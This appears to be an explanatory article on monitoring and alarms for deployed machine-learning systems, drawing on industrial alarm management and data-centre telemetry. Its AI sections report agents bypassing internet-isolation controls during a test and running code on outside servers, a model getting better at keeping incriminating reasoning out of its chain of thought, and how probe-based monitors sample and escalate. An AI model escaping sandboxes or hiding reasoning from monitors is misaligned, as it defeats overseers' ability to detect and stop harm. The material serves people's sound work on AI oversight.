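# Monitoring and alerting on the internal telemetry of deployed machine learning systems

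## What can be measured in a running model

Monitoring a machine learning system means recording what it does while it runs, and deciding in advance which readings should alert a person and which should stop the system. Telemetry is the set of measurements that a system sends out about itself. Operators of industrial plants set alarms on telemetry such as temperatures, pressures and flows long before neural networks were run as public services, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The operator of a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which answers in text) can monitor hardware temperatures, the text that goes in and out, the model's use of other software, and millions of numbers computed inside the model for each request.

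### Weights, layers, activations and tokens

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes the list from the layer before, multiplies its entries by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W is the table of weights, b is a second set of stored numbers, f is the simple function and h is the outgoing list, whose entries are called activations. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, while the activations change with the input.

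Developers train a network by starting from random weights and running it on a very large number of examples. After each batch, a procedure measures how far the output was from the wanted output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network does the task, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally, represent whatever helped reduce the error, so no engineer chose what the 1,207th activation in layer 20 represents.

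Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes all the tokens so far through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The layers also mix information between tokens, so the activations at the word "bank" depend on whether "river" came earlier.

At each layer, every token has its own list of activations. Researchers at Anthropic write a layer's activations as a table with T rows and d columns, where T is the number of tokens and d is the number of activations per token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with 60 layers and 5,000 activations per token in each layer produces 60 such tables, containing 300 million numbers in total.

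### What counts as deployed

Monitoring needs a broader definition of deployment than the everyday one, in which a model is deployed once customers can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and models run in all three. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff, for example to write code. During research, models also run as agents, which work through tools such as a command line or a web browser, taking one step at a time and using the result to choose the next. They do this in tests and in reinforcement learning, a form of training that has the model attempt tasks repeatedly and reinforces whatever scores well.

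An agent can do damage during a test. In July 2026, agents running an internal OpenAI model bypassed the controls meant to cut them off from the internet during a cybersecurity test, and ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Spanish-language news account, Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct that departs from what the developer intends) for those tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, explains that the company had concentrated the monitors on internal use of its most advanced models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. For models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI then required monitoring of all reinforcement learning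 and all evaluations that involve tools.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model works with tools. This monitoring takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). So "deployed" has to cover use by customers, use by staff, and agents acting through tools in training or tests.

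### One request, step by step

Suppose a firm's accounting software asks a language model to find last month's unpaid invoices and email each client a reminder. The provider (the company that runs the model) and the customer (the firm) can record different things about this request.

| Signal | Form | Provider | Customer using the model over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip temperature, error counts | Degrees, counts | Yes, or the cloud company that owns the machines | No |
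| Response time | Seconds | Yes | Yes, including the network journey |
| Input and output text | Text | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | Numbers without a unit | Yes | Normally no |
| Chain of thought | Mostly readable text | Yes | In full, in summary or not at all, as the provider chooses |
| Tool calls | Structured text | The call and the result sent back | Yes, and also the effects, where the customer runs the tool |

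The request first reaches a server of GPUs, the chips that carry out the multiplications. The default list in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, the documentation for a program that collects readings from the company's chips, includes chip and memory temperatures, power draw, error codes and counts of remapped memory rows. An optional health reading is 0 for pass, 10 for warn and 20 for fail. Each reading has a published definition. For example, NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* defines field 150 as the GPU's temperature in degrees Celsius. Operators still have to read the definitions closely. One of the optional error metrics counts samples in a time window, whether or not they belong to the same incident, so its value depends on how often the operator collects samples.

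Both the customer and the provider can measure response time. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, defines separate metrics for each in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*. The customer's metrics cover the number of tokens used, the duration of the whole operation, the wait for the first chunk of output and the time per chunk after that. A separate provider metric records how long the request took. If the customer's figure jumps while the provider's stays flat, the network is probably the first thing to check.

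The customer's software can log the text itself, keeping one record per call to the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines such a record, named after the operation and the model. An ordinary customer can learn little more than this about the model from outside.

Activations exist only on the machine that runs the model, so a provider's customers receive only the model's text output. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights and runs it on their own hardware can read all of its activations. Providers train small classifiers, called probes, on activations. Each probe detects one property, such as whether a request is an attempt at misuse. OpenAI added probes for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

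*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that an observer with the whole input and unlimited powers of analysis would gain nothing by reading a model's activations, because the input determines them once the weights are fixed. Real observers have limited powers of analysis, so activations can help them. By a middle layer, the model has already processed the text extensively, and a probe can reuse that processing with little compute.

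Before it answers, the model may write out its reasoning, called the chain of thought. For the invoice request, this might be a few lines on which database to query and how to treat a client who has paid in part. The chain of thought is an unusually convenient signal because people can read it without training a classifier, but the model can also shape it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring.

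A model may also do some of its computation without writing it out as text. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, describes recurrent depth, a method OpenAI used for part of Astra. A model built this way passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. The safety experts in Kahn's article worry that this brings us closer to a point where people can no longer monitor agents' reasoning.

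Finally, the model needs access to the invoices. It cannot open a database itself, so it produces text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model as new input. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the examples of looking up a customer's purchase history and sending an email to a colleague. In the invoice case, the tools run on the firm's own computers. The provider sees the call and the result, but only the firm can check whether the emails went to the right people.

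### Four counts and four rates

Any monitor that sorts cases into suspicious and unsuspicious makes two kinds of error. For example, a hypothetical monitor might examine 1,000 requests, 20 of which try to get help breaking into a computer.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in attempts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

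The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 16 of 65, or about 25%.

Three in four flags in this table are wrong, even with a false-positive rate of 5%, which people often take to mean that 95% of flags are right. If break-in attempts were rarer, an even larger share of the same monitor's flags would be wrong.

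An operator with live traffic sees only part of the table. Reviewers can calculate precision by opening the 65 flagged requests, but the four missed attempts are among the 935 requests that nobody opens, so recall stays unknown unless someone samples those requests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass as harmless to the next stage of review. In the invented example, that would be about 47 requests, containing on average 0.2 of the four missed attempts. Sampling at this rate therefore helps estimate recall only when traffic is large.

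The rates also depend on what counts as one case, because a monitor may check an agent many times during a long task. Gao gives the example of a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate per check. If a harmless task contains ten checks and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone comparing two monitors needs to know whether their false-positive rates are per check or per task.

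### From a measurement to a stop

A chip temperature of 71 degrees is a measurement, and so is a probe's score of 0.83 on a request. A flag is a mark that a program puts on a case after comparing the measurement with a threshold. Most flags don't need anyone's attention. An alarm is a flag that requires a person to act. An interlock automatically stops or limits the system when a condition is met.

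The system OpenAI described in August 2026 follows most of these steps. Probes score the activations at every token the model produces. Flagged activity passes to automated investigators, which examine tool calls, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system raises the alarm by paging the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People carry out this pause, so it is not an interlock.

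*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models. When a probe's score on a request exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure against misuse instead of continuing the answer.

Engineers design boilers and chips to withstand known pressures and temperatures, and they set alarms somewhere below those limits. For a probe's score on a language model, developers have no such design limit to work from. A developer might set the threshold at 0.8 because, on a collection of labelled examples, 0.8 caught most of the bad cases with a tolerable number of false flags. The same score may mean something else for a request unlike any of those examples.

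OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar difficulty with the company's measurements in general. Nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so OpenAI relies on proxies from more constrained settings and treats how well these carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. For alarms, the more specific question is what a limit means when nobody designed the quantity it applies to.

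## Industrial plants: sensors, alarm limits, interlocks and archives

In an industrial plant, engineers set an alarm by working backwards from a known point of harm, such as the temperature at which a vessel's contents start to decompose. The number of alarms has caused more trouble than deciding where to set them. Designers long assumed that each extra alarm made a plant safer, but two serious accidents did much to discredit that idea.

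### From a temperature to an alarm limit

In an invented chemical reactor, two liquids react at about 80 °C in a stirred tank. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water in a jacket around the tank carries away. The thermometer is a platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises predictably with temperature, from 100 ohms at 0 °C to about 131 ohms at 80 °C. A transmitter converts the resistance into a current that ranges from 4 milliamps at 0 °C to 20 milliamps at 200 °C, so 80 °C gives 10.4 milliamps. Because even 0 °C produces 4 milliamps, a cut wire, which carries no current, can't be mistaken for a cold tank.

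To calibrate the sensor, a technician puts it in a bath of known temperature and corrects any difference. Suppose it then stays accurate to within 1 °C until the next check, and the temperature in good batches stays between 77 and 83 °C. To set the alarm limit, plant engineers start from the harm they want to prevent, rather than from 83 °C, above which readings are unusual.

At 120 °C, the mixture begins to decompose and produces heat faster than any cooling can remove it. An interlock therefore shuts off the feed and opens an emergency cooling line when the sensor reads 105 °C. The temperature can rise another 10 degrees before the extra cooling takes effect, and the sensor may read 1 degree low, so the mixture reaches 116 °C at worst.

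The alarm has to come earlier, so that the operator can fix the fault without a shutdown. If the cooling water fails, the temperature rises by at most 1 degree a minute. The operator needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to find the cause and 3 to start the standby pump, and the reactor needs 4 more before the temperature stops rising. That makes 12 minutes. In symbols,

A ≤ T − r·t − e

where A is the alarm limit, T the interlock limit, r the fastest credible rise, t the time that operator and process need, and e the combined error of the two sensors, one for the alarm and one for the interlock. The result is 105 − 1 × 12 − 2 = 91 °C, and the engineers might choose 90.

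If the temperature could rise by 2 degrees a minute, the same formula would give an alarm limit of 79 °C, which is inside the normal range, so the alarm would sound during good batches. No alarm limit works for such a reactor, and its owner has to find a quicker remedy than the standby pump or rely on the interlock alone.

A reading that hovers around 90 °C would set off the alarm again and again. Engineers prevent this with a deadband, which *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin of the US National Institutes of Health, describes as a set distance that the reading must fall back before the alarm clears. With a deadband of 2 degrees, the alarm sounds at 90 and clears at 88. Delays can also reduce repeated alarms. An on-delay makes the system wait, say 30 seconds, before it sounds the alarm, and an off-delay keeps the alarm active for a while after the reading returns to normal. The on-delay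 leaves the operator less time to respond. In the example, the temperature rises half a degree during the delay, and setting the limit at 90 instead of 91 leaves room for that.

In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, two engineers who chaired the alarm committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA), mention counts of more than 100,000 repeating alarms a day. They say that a deadband of 1% or an off-delay of 5 seconds dramatically reduces the repetition.

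Alarms also need priorities so that the operator knows which to deal with first. The priority usually depends on how bad the consequence is and how much time remains. Dunn and Sands count only the consequence that the operator can prevent. If the operator ignores the alarm at 90 °C, the plant will probably lose a batch when the interlock acts. The decomposition at 120 °C would require a second failure, so it does not count toward this alarm's priority. Some control systems had a cruder built-in rule that raised an alarm's priority as the reading moved further from normal. Dunn and Sands reject that rule because a reading can be far from normal without requiring urgent action.

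### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let out excess pressure. It then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the indicator light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light was working correctly, but the operators had no equally direct reading of the valve's position.

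Emergency cooling came on automatically. The operators misunderstood the state of the plant. Their training had conditioned them to worry about the system filling up with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that if they had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised this danger during the design but never resolved it. Several instruments went off scale. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Many alarms were lit even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 lit.

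Besides the alarms, the Commission blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a failure to pass on earlier warnings, including one prompted by a similar stuck valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. It is hard to say how much a better alarm system alone would have changed.

Over the next fifteen years, many plants replaced panels of wired lamps with computer screens. Adding an alarm then took only a new setting instead of a lamp and a cable, so the number of alarms grew. The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a computer-based system. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the plant, and a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The operators tried for hours to keep the unit running. Liquid backed up into the pipework leading to the flare, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

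The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, with two operators on duty. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, whereas a single alarm in the reactor example needed 12 minutes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excess of alarms among the failings, along with screens that gave no overview of the process, poor instrument maintenance and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also faults the attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down.

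### The alarm standards

Five years after Milford Haven, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. EEMUA says users of such systems wrote it with input from HSE. ISA published its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 62682 in 2014 and a second edition in 2022. PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes both standards as aligned with the EEMUA guide.

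The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). According to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), the new edition aligns its terms with the latest standards and adds material on remote sites. The regulator's guidance, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, still lists the third edition of EEMUA 191 and the 2015 British version of IEC 62682.

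All these documents rest on the rule that an alarm must require the operator to do something. If nobody can name the action, the signal isn't an alarm. Dunn and Sands find that plants commonly break this rule by using alarms to make operators "aware" of a condition. Such messages belong on a separate list of alerts, which the operator can read when there is time.

Plants apply the rule through a review called rationalization. A team of operators and engineers records, for each alarm, the probable cause, the right response, the consequence of doing nothing and the time available to respond. Alarms without a response are no longer classed as alarms. Dunn and Sands say that a review often removes half of all alarms, and that some reviews have changed 80% of the priorities, mostly downwards. They also mention one alarm that had stayed active for 13 years, and a survey in which about 30% of long-standing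 alarms concerned equipment that was off because nobody needed it.

Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, engineers at the chemical company Solvay, describe such a review at a plant in Pasadena, Texas. Most alarms there had "critical" priority by default. Operators had three or four pages of active alarms, and the alarm horn had been off since the plant started up, so failures of pumps and other utilities sometimes went unnoticed until production stopped. The team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months. Afterwards, the alarm load was 84% lower, 10 to 12 alarms were active at a time, and the plant switched the horn on.

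The team met twice a month for at most 5.5 hours, or about 66 hours in total. That allowed at most 26 seconds per alarm, so the team must have dealt with many alarms in groups. The results come from the plant's own staff, who had worked with the software's suppliers, and they measure alarms rather than accidents. Still, operators are better placed with a dozen active alarms and a horn they can hear than with four pages of alarms and no horn.

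The standards also contain target rates. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects them from ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 as they stood at the time:

| Measure, for one operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
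| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms active for over 24 hours | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The average comes from the same kind of reasoning as the 12 minutes in the example. The guide assumes that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the fault and see the reading start to recover, which allows for six alarms an hour. Dunn and Sands estimate that an operator can manage at most about 12 an hour and consider more than 30 very likely too demanding. They add that not everyone agrees with these numbers, and that the right figure depends on the process and on how complicated the responses are. The IChemE guide likewise tells smaller plants and other industries to work out their own figures.

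An alarm flood begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate drops below 5 in 10 minutes. The gap between the two thresholds acts as a deadband. Plants need to measure floods separately because an average hides them. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods, so the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have raised the monthly average by only 0.06 alarms per period. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful.

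Rationalization does not fully solve this, because one failure can set off many alarms that are each correct. When a turbine stops, for example, pressures and flows around it leave their normal ranges. Some systems therefore suppress the alarms that always follow a known event and keep the few that would help the operator. This suppression needs its own controls. An operator can also silence a single alarm by hand, which the standards call shelving, until a time limit restores it. According to Dunn and Sands, plants without such limits often discover a silenced alarm only after the accident it should have prevented.

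### Independent safety systems

The reactor's interlock is there in case the alarm or the operator fails. It normally has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, because a fault in the ordinary control system may be the cause of the emergency. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety interlocks in process plants, covers their design, testing and maintenance. Chips that slow down or shut off when they overheat follow the same principle on a much smaller scale.

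The standard rates an interlock by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does nothing when it should act. Level 1 covers average probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01, level 2 between 0.01 and 0.001, and level 3 between 0.001 and 0.0001.

An interlock is idle most of the time, so a valve can seize without anyone noticing until the next test. If such hidden faults appear at a rate of λ per year and staff test the system every T years, each fault goes undetected for T/2 years on average, and the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With 0.02 faults a year, this probability is 0.01 if staff test yearly and 0.005 if they test every six months.

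Engineers then multiply how often the initial fault occurs by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If the reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the interlock fails one time in a hundred, the mixture decomposes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the alarm and the interlock used the same thermometer, a fault in it would disable both, and the mixture would decompose much more often than calculated.

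False trips also do harm, because each one ruins a batch and restarting a plant is risky. A single sensor that is sensitive enough to catch every real emergency tends to trip too often. Engineers therefore install three sensors and set the interlock to act when any two indicate an emergency.

Suppose that each sensor trips falsely with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A false trip of the whole system needs exactly two false readings, which can happen in three ways, or three. The probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.0003. If each sensor also misses a real emergency with probability 0.01, the same sum gives the chance that the vote misses it:

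| Arrangement | False trip | Missed emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either one trips | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two sensors, both must trip | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Three sensors, any two trip | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Using two sensors can reduce either error but roughly doubles the other. Using three reduces both by a factor of more than 30.

Real sensors are never quite independent. One technician may calibrate all three against the same faulty bath, or the same deposit may build up on each of them. If 5% of the false readings have a shared cause that affects all three sensors, those readings contribute 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The remaining independent errors bring the total to nearly 0.0008, more than two and a half times the figure in the table. A fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would not remove the shared errors, so designers who need very low probabilities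 often mix sensors that work on different principles.

### What the archive keeps

Much of what investigators could reconstruct about the accident at Three Mile Island came from a data recorder that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed temporarily for the start-up and never removed. The President's Commission noted that the nuclear regulator did not require such a recorder as standard equipment.

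Modern plants keep a permanent archive, which the industry calls a historian. A plant that reads 10,000 sensors every second produces 864 million readings a day, and most of them are the same as the sensor's previous reading. Historians save space in two main ways.

The simpler way is again a deadband. The historian stores a reading only if it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, such as 0.5 degrees for the reactor. A constant temperature takes up almost no space, but one that rises evenly adds an entry every half degree, although two points and a straight line would describe the whole rise.

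The other method, swinging-door compression, uses that line. It starts from the last stored point and a permitted error E. For each new reading, the historian finds the slopes that would take a straight line from the stored point to within E of the reading. It keeps only the slopes that also fit all the earlier readings since that point, so the range narrows like a closing door. When no slope is left, the historian stores the reading just before the latest one and starts again from there.

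Suppose the last stored value is 80.0 °C at minute 0 and E is 0.5. The next five readings, one a minute, are 81.0, 82.1, 83.0, 83.0 and 83.0. The first allows slopes from 0.5 to 1.5 degrees a minute. The range narrows to between 0.83 and 1.17 after the third reading, and to between 0.83 and 0.875 after the fourth. The fifth would need a slope of 0.7 or less, which is below that range, so the historian stores the value at minute 4. The swinging door stores one of the five readings, whereas an ordinary deadband of 0.5 would have stored three.

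Interpolating linearly between the stored points gives 82.25 °C at minute 3, when the sensor measured 83.0 °C, so the error is 0.75 °C, which is more than E. The error can approach 2E in this version of the method, while other versions add a stricter test to keep it within E. Either way, the archive permanently loses a fluctuation of 0.3 °C. That is acceptable if the engineer who chose E knew that changes of this size don't matter in the reactor, but it removes useful evidence if they turn out to be the first sign of a failing pump.

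### What the method assumes

The alarm limit of 90 °C requires a good thermometer whose readings mean the same thing from year to year, and an outside reference for technicians to check it against. The chemistry must determine a temperature at which harm begins, and people must be able to find that temperature before an accident. There must also be an upper bound, r, on how fast the temperature can approach that point, because without r in the formula nobody can calculate how many minutes of warning the alarm gives.

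The method also assumes that the operator knows how to respond. Dunn and Sands name operators never having learned the response to an alarm as a common problem, and in that case the 12 minutes are useless.

Even in plants, fixed alarm settings do not suit every situation. Low pressure behind a pump is a fault only when the pump is running, and in batch production a priority that is right for one step may be wrong for the next. Solvay's engineers made the pump's pressure alarm depend on whether the pump was running. NIH describes the general form of this method, in which software changes alarm limits and priorities with the state of the equipment. It works because a pump or turbine has only a few states, which engineers can name in advance and sensors can detect.

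Lastly, the process does not react to the monitoring. Sensors corrode and valves stick, sometimes several at once, but a reactor's contents heat up the same way whether the alarm is set at 90 °C or 95 °C.

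## Computing fleets: service metrics, chip temperatures and silent errors

A web service such as a search engine runs on thousands of computers, and at any moment some of them are broken. Operators once alerted someone when a machine failed or a processor was busy, much as a plant sets alarms on each vessel. Conference slides published by USENIX (2016) quote a Google handbook that describes alerts for single-machine failures as too noisy to act on. When one machine fails, others take over its requests, so users usually notice nothing.

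### Paging people for what users feel

Monitoring software collects named numbers, called metrics, from every machine at regular intervals, say every 15 seconds, and stores each value with its time. The stored values of one metric form a time series. Many metrics are counters that only go up. If a service's count of failed requests rises from 40,210 to 40,377 in five minutes, and its count of all requests rises by 8,333, then about 2% of requests in that period failed. An alerting rule is a condition on a rate like this one, and the software tests it with every new reading.

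Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the same handbook, distinguishes symptoms from causes. Slow responses are a symptom, and an overloaded processor is one possible cause. Google advises its teams to put much more effort into catching symptoms than causes, and to page someone about a cause only when it is definite and imminent. A page is an alert that interrupts a person immediately, even at night. Google's engineers think they can respond urgently to only a few pages a day, far fewer than the six alarms an hour in the plant guides.

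A rule on slow responses also catches faults nobody anticipated, but it fires only once users are already affected. That delay is acceptable for a web service, which can tolerate some failed requests, though it would not be for a reactor.

If a team can measure only four things, Google recommends latency (how long requests take), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the service is). Averages can hide problems in all four. A service with an average latency of 100 milliseconds can still take 5 seconds to answer one request in a hundred. If a web page needs 70 independent requests to that service, the chance that none is slow is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, so about half of visitors wait 5 seconds. Google therefore counts the requests in each latency range instead of averaging their latencies.

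### An error budget, worked through

A service-level objective is a target for the share of requests that succeed over a period, such as 99.9% in 30 days. The operator has to define success, for example as an error-free answer within two seconds. The remaining 0.1% of requests is the error budget, which Google Cloud's *Alerting on budget burn rate* defines as (1 − objective) × the number of requests in the period.

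Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour, or 72 million in 30 days, and is permitted to fail 0.1% of them. Its budget is 72,000 failures. A faulty software update makes 2% of requests fail, or 2,000 an hour, which uses up the budget in 36 hours. The burn rate is the actual failure rate divided by the permitted one, here 2% / 0.1% = 20.

The simplest rule would alert whenever the failure rate over the past ten minutes reached 0.1%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates that this rule could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its objective. Google suggests paging someone when the service has used 2% of its error budget (the failures its objective allows) within one hour, or 5% within six hours. If it has used 10% within three days, Google suggests opening a ticket, which can wait until the next working day.

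In the example, 2% of the budget is 1,440 failures. The faulty update causes that many in 43 minutes, and a total outage would cause that many in 52 seconds, so the rule reacts faster to worse faults. A small fault that causes 120 failures an hour never triggers a page, although it would exhaust the budget in 25 days. The three-day rule opens a ticket for it after 60 hours.

If engineers withdraw the update after two hours, the service has lost 4,000 requests, or 5.6% of its budget. The average failure rate over the past hour stays above the threshold for another 17 minutes, which would keep the alarm on. Google therefore also requires the failure rate over the past five minutes to exceed the same threshold, which clears this alarm in under two minutes.

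The method needs plenty of traffic. At 10 requests an hour, a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget and pages someone immediately.

The owner of a service-level objective can change it, unlike the temperature at which a reactor's contents decompose. Google suggests lowering the objective if users would be just as happy. Engineers on Bigtable, a Google storage system, were spending so much time on alerts that they often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its latency target, switched off email alerts, and used the time to fix the underlying causes.

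### Metrics of a language-model service

A language-model server handles a request in two stages. It first runs the whole prompt through the model at once, then produces the answer token by token. The time to first token covers any wait in a queue plus the first stage, and the time per token covers the second stage.

Operators measure the time to the first token and the time per later token separately because answers vary in length. If the first token takes 0.6 seconds and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, an answer of 50 tokens takes 1.6 seconds and one of 500 tokens takes 10.6 seconds. A threshold of 5 seconds on the total time would flag every long answer.

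The server also needs memory for each conversation. At every layer, the model computes numbers for each token that it uses again when processing later tokens, so the server caches them instead of recomputing them. A model with 60 layers that caches 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 246 kilobytes per token, or 2.46 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. If 64 gigabytes remain after the weights are loaded, the server can hold 26 such conversations. The 27th has to wait, or the server has to drop another conversation's cache and recompute it later.

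The cache therefore often limits the service. When it is full, the queue grows and the time to first token rises, while conversations already in progress may continue at normal speed. If the time per token rises instead, the server may be processing too many requests at once, or its chips may have slowed down.

Under Google's principle, time to first token should trigger a page because users notice it, while cache use should only appear on a dashboard. Google makes an exception for resources that are about to run out, such as a disk that will be full in four hours. The exception fits this cache less well, because an efficient server may keep it nearly full all day. A growing queue is a better warning. All of these metrics can look normal while the answers get worse.

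### Clocks, memory errors and fault codes

Monitoring also covers the chips that run the service. NVIDIA's command-line tool for its GPUs displays readings including clock speeds and memory errors. Clock speed is the number of steps a chip carries out per second. When a chip lowers its clock speed to limit heat or power, which engineers call throttling, everything running on it slows down.

A low clock speed may have a harmless explanation, so the driver (the software the computer uses to control the chip) also reports the reason. NVIDIA's *nvmlClocksEventReasons* lists the possible reasons, including power limits, overheating and user settings. The cause may also be in another chip. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2024), GPUs in a "sync boost" group all run at the lowest clock speed that any of them needs, so the operator has to check the other members to find which one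 is slowing the group.

The two main kinds of memory error are corrected and uncorrected. The memory stores extra check bits with the data. If one bit flips, the hardware uses the pattern of failed checks to find and correct it, then adds one to a counter. If two bits flip in the same word, the hardware can usually detect the error but not repair it, and the program using that data normally has to stop. A few corrected errors need no action, but the program may lose hours of work from a single uncorrected one. If errors recur in one row of memory, the chip replaces that row with a spare.

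NVIDIA's driver also writes numbered fault codes, called Xid errors, to the system log. Code 79 means the computer can no longer reach the GPU, usually because of a hardware problem. Code 31 means a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to access. This is more often caused by a software bug, so replacing the chip after every code 31 would discard many working chips.

### Thermal limits and leaks

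GPUs have interlocks against overheating. A user's post in the NVIDIA forum thread *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature* gives the limits for one workstation card, the A4000:

| Limit | Temperature | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 °C | Normal control, for example of the fans |
| Maximum operating | 98 °C | Software lowers the clock to stay below it |
| Slowdown | 100 °C | Hardware cuts the clock by half or more |
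| Shutdown | 103 °C | The card switches off |

The same user saw thermal slowdowns at 90 °C, so the published limits may not predict exactly when a card slows down.

The thermal limits have to act automatically because chips heat up fast. Suppose a chip produces 1,000 watts of heat, and the chip and the metal plate that cools it absorb 500 joules for each degree they warm. If the coolant stops, the temperature rises by 2 degrees a second, from 70 °C to 100 °C in 15 seconds. No alarm limit could give a person the 8 minutes that the operator in the reactor example needed to respond.

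Newer versions of the tool give the limits relative to the card's maximum operating temperature. In another forum thread, *Nvidia-smi GPU T.Limit/ GPU Shutdown T.Limit Temp*, a card at 39 °C has a "T.Limit" reading of 50, with slowdown at −2 and shutdown at −7. The reading is the margin left before the maximum, so it falls as the card heats up. An old rule that fires above 85 would not fire on this reading however hot the card became.

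Liquid cooling adds the risk of leaks. TechSpot puts the power draw of a typical data-centre rack at 7 to 20 kilowatts. Supermicro's data sheet *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* gives 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack with 72 GPUs. Air cannot easily carry away that much heat from one rack. *Leak Detection and Intervention*, by Berktold, Gullbrand and colleagues, points out that liquid can, but that it may leak next to sensitive electronics.

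NVIDIA specifies leak detectors at three levels for these racks. Sensors inside each tray monitor the plates on the chips and the pipes that feed them. Sensing ropes, which detect liquid anywhere along their length, run beside the rack's piping, and more ropes and sensors cover the data centre.

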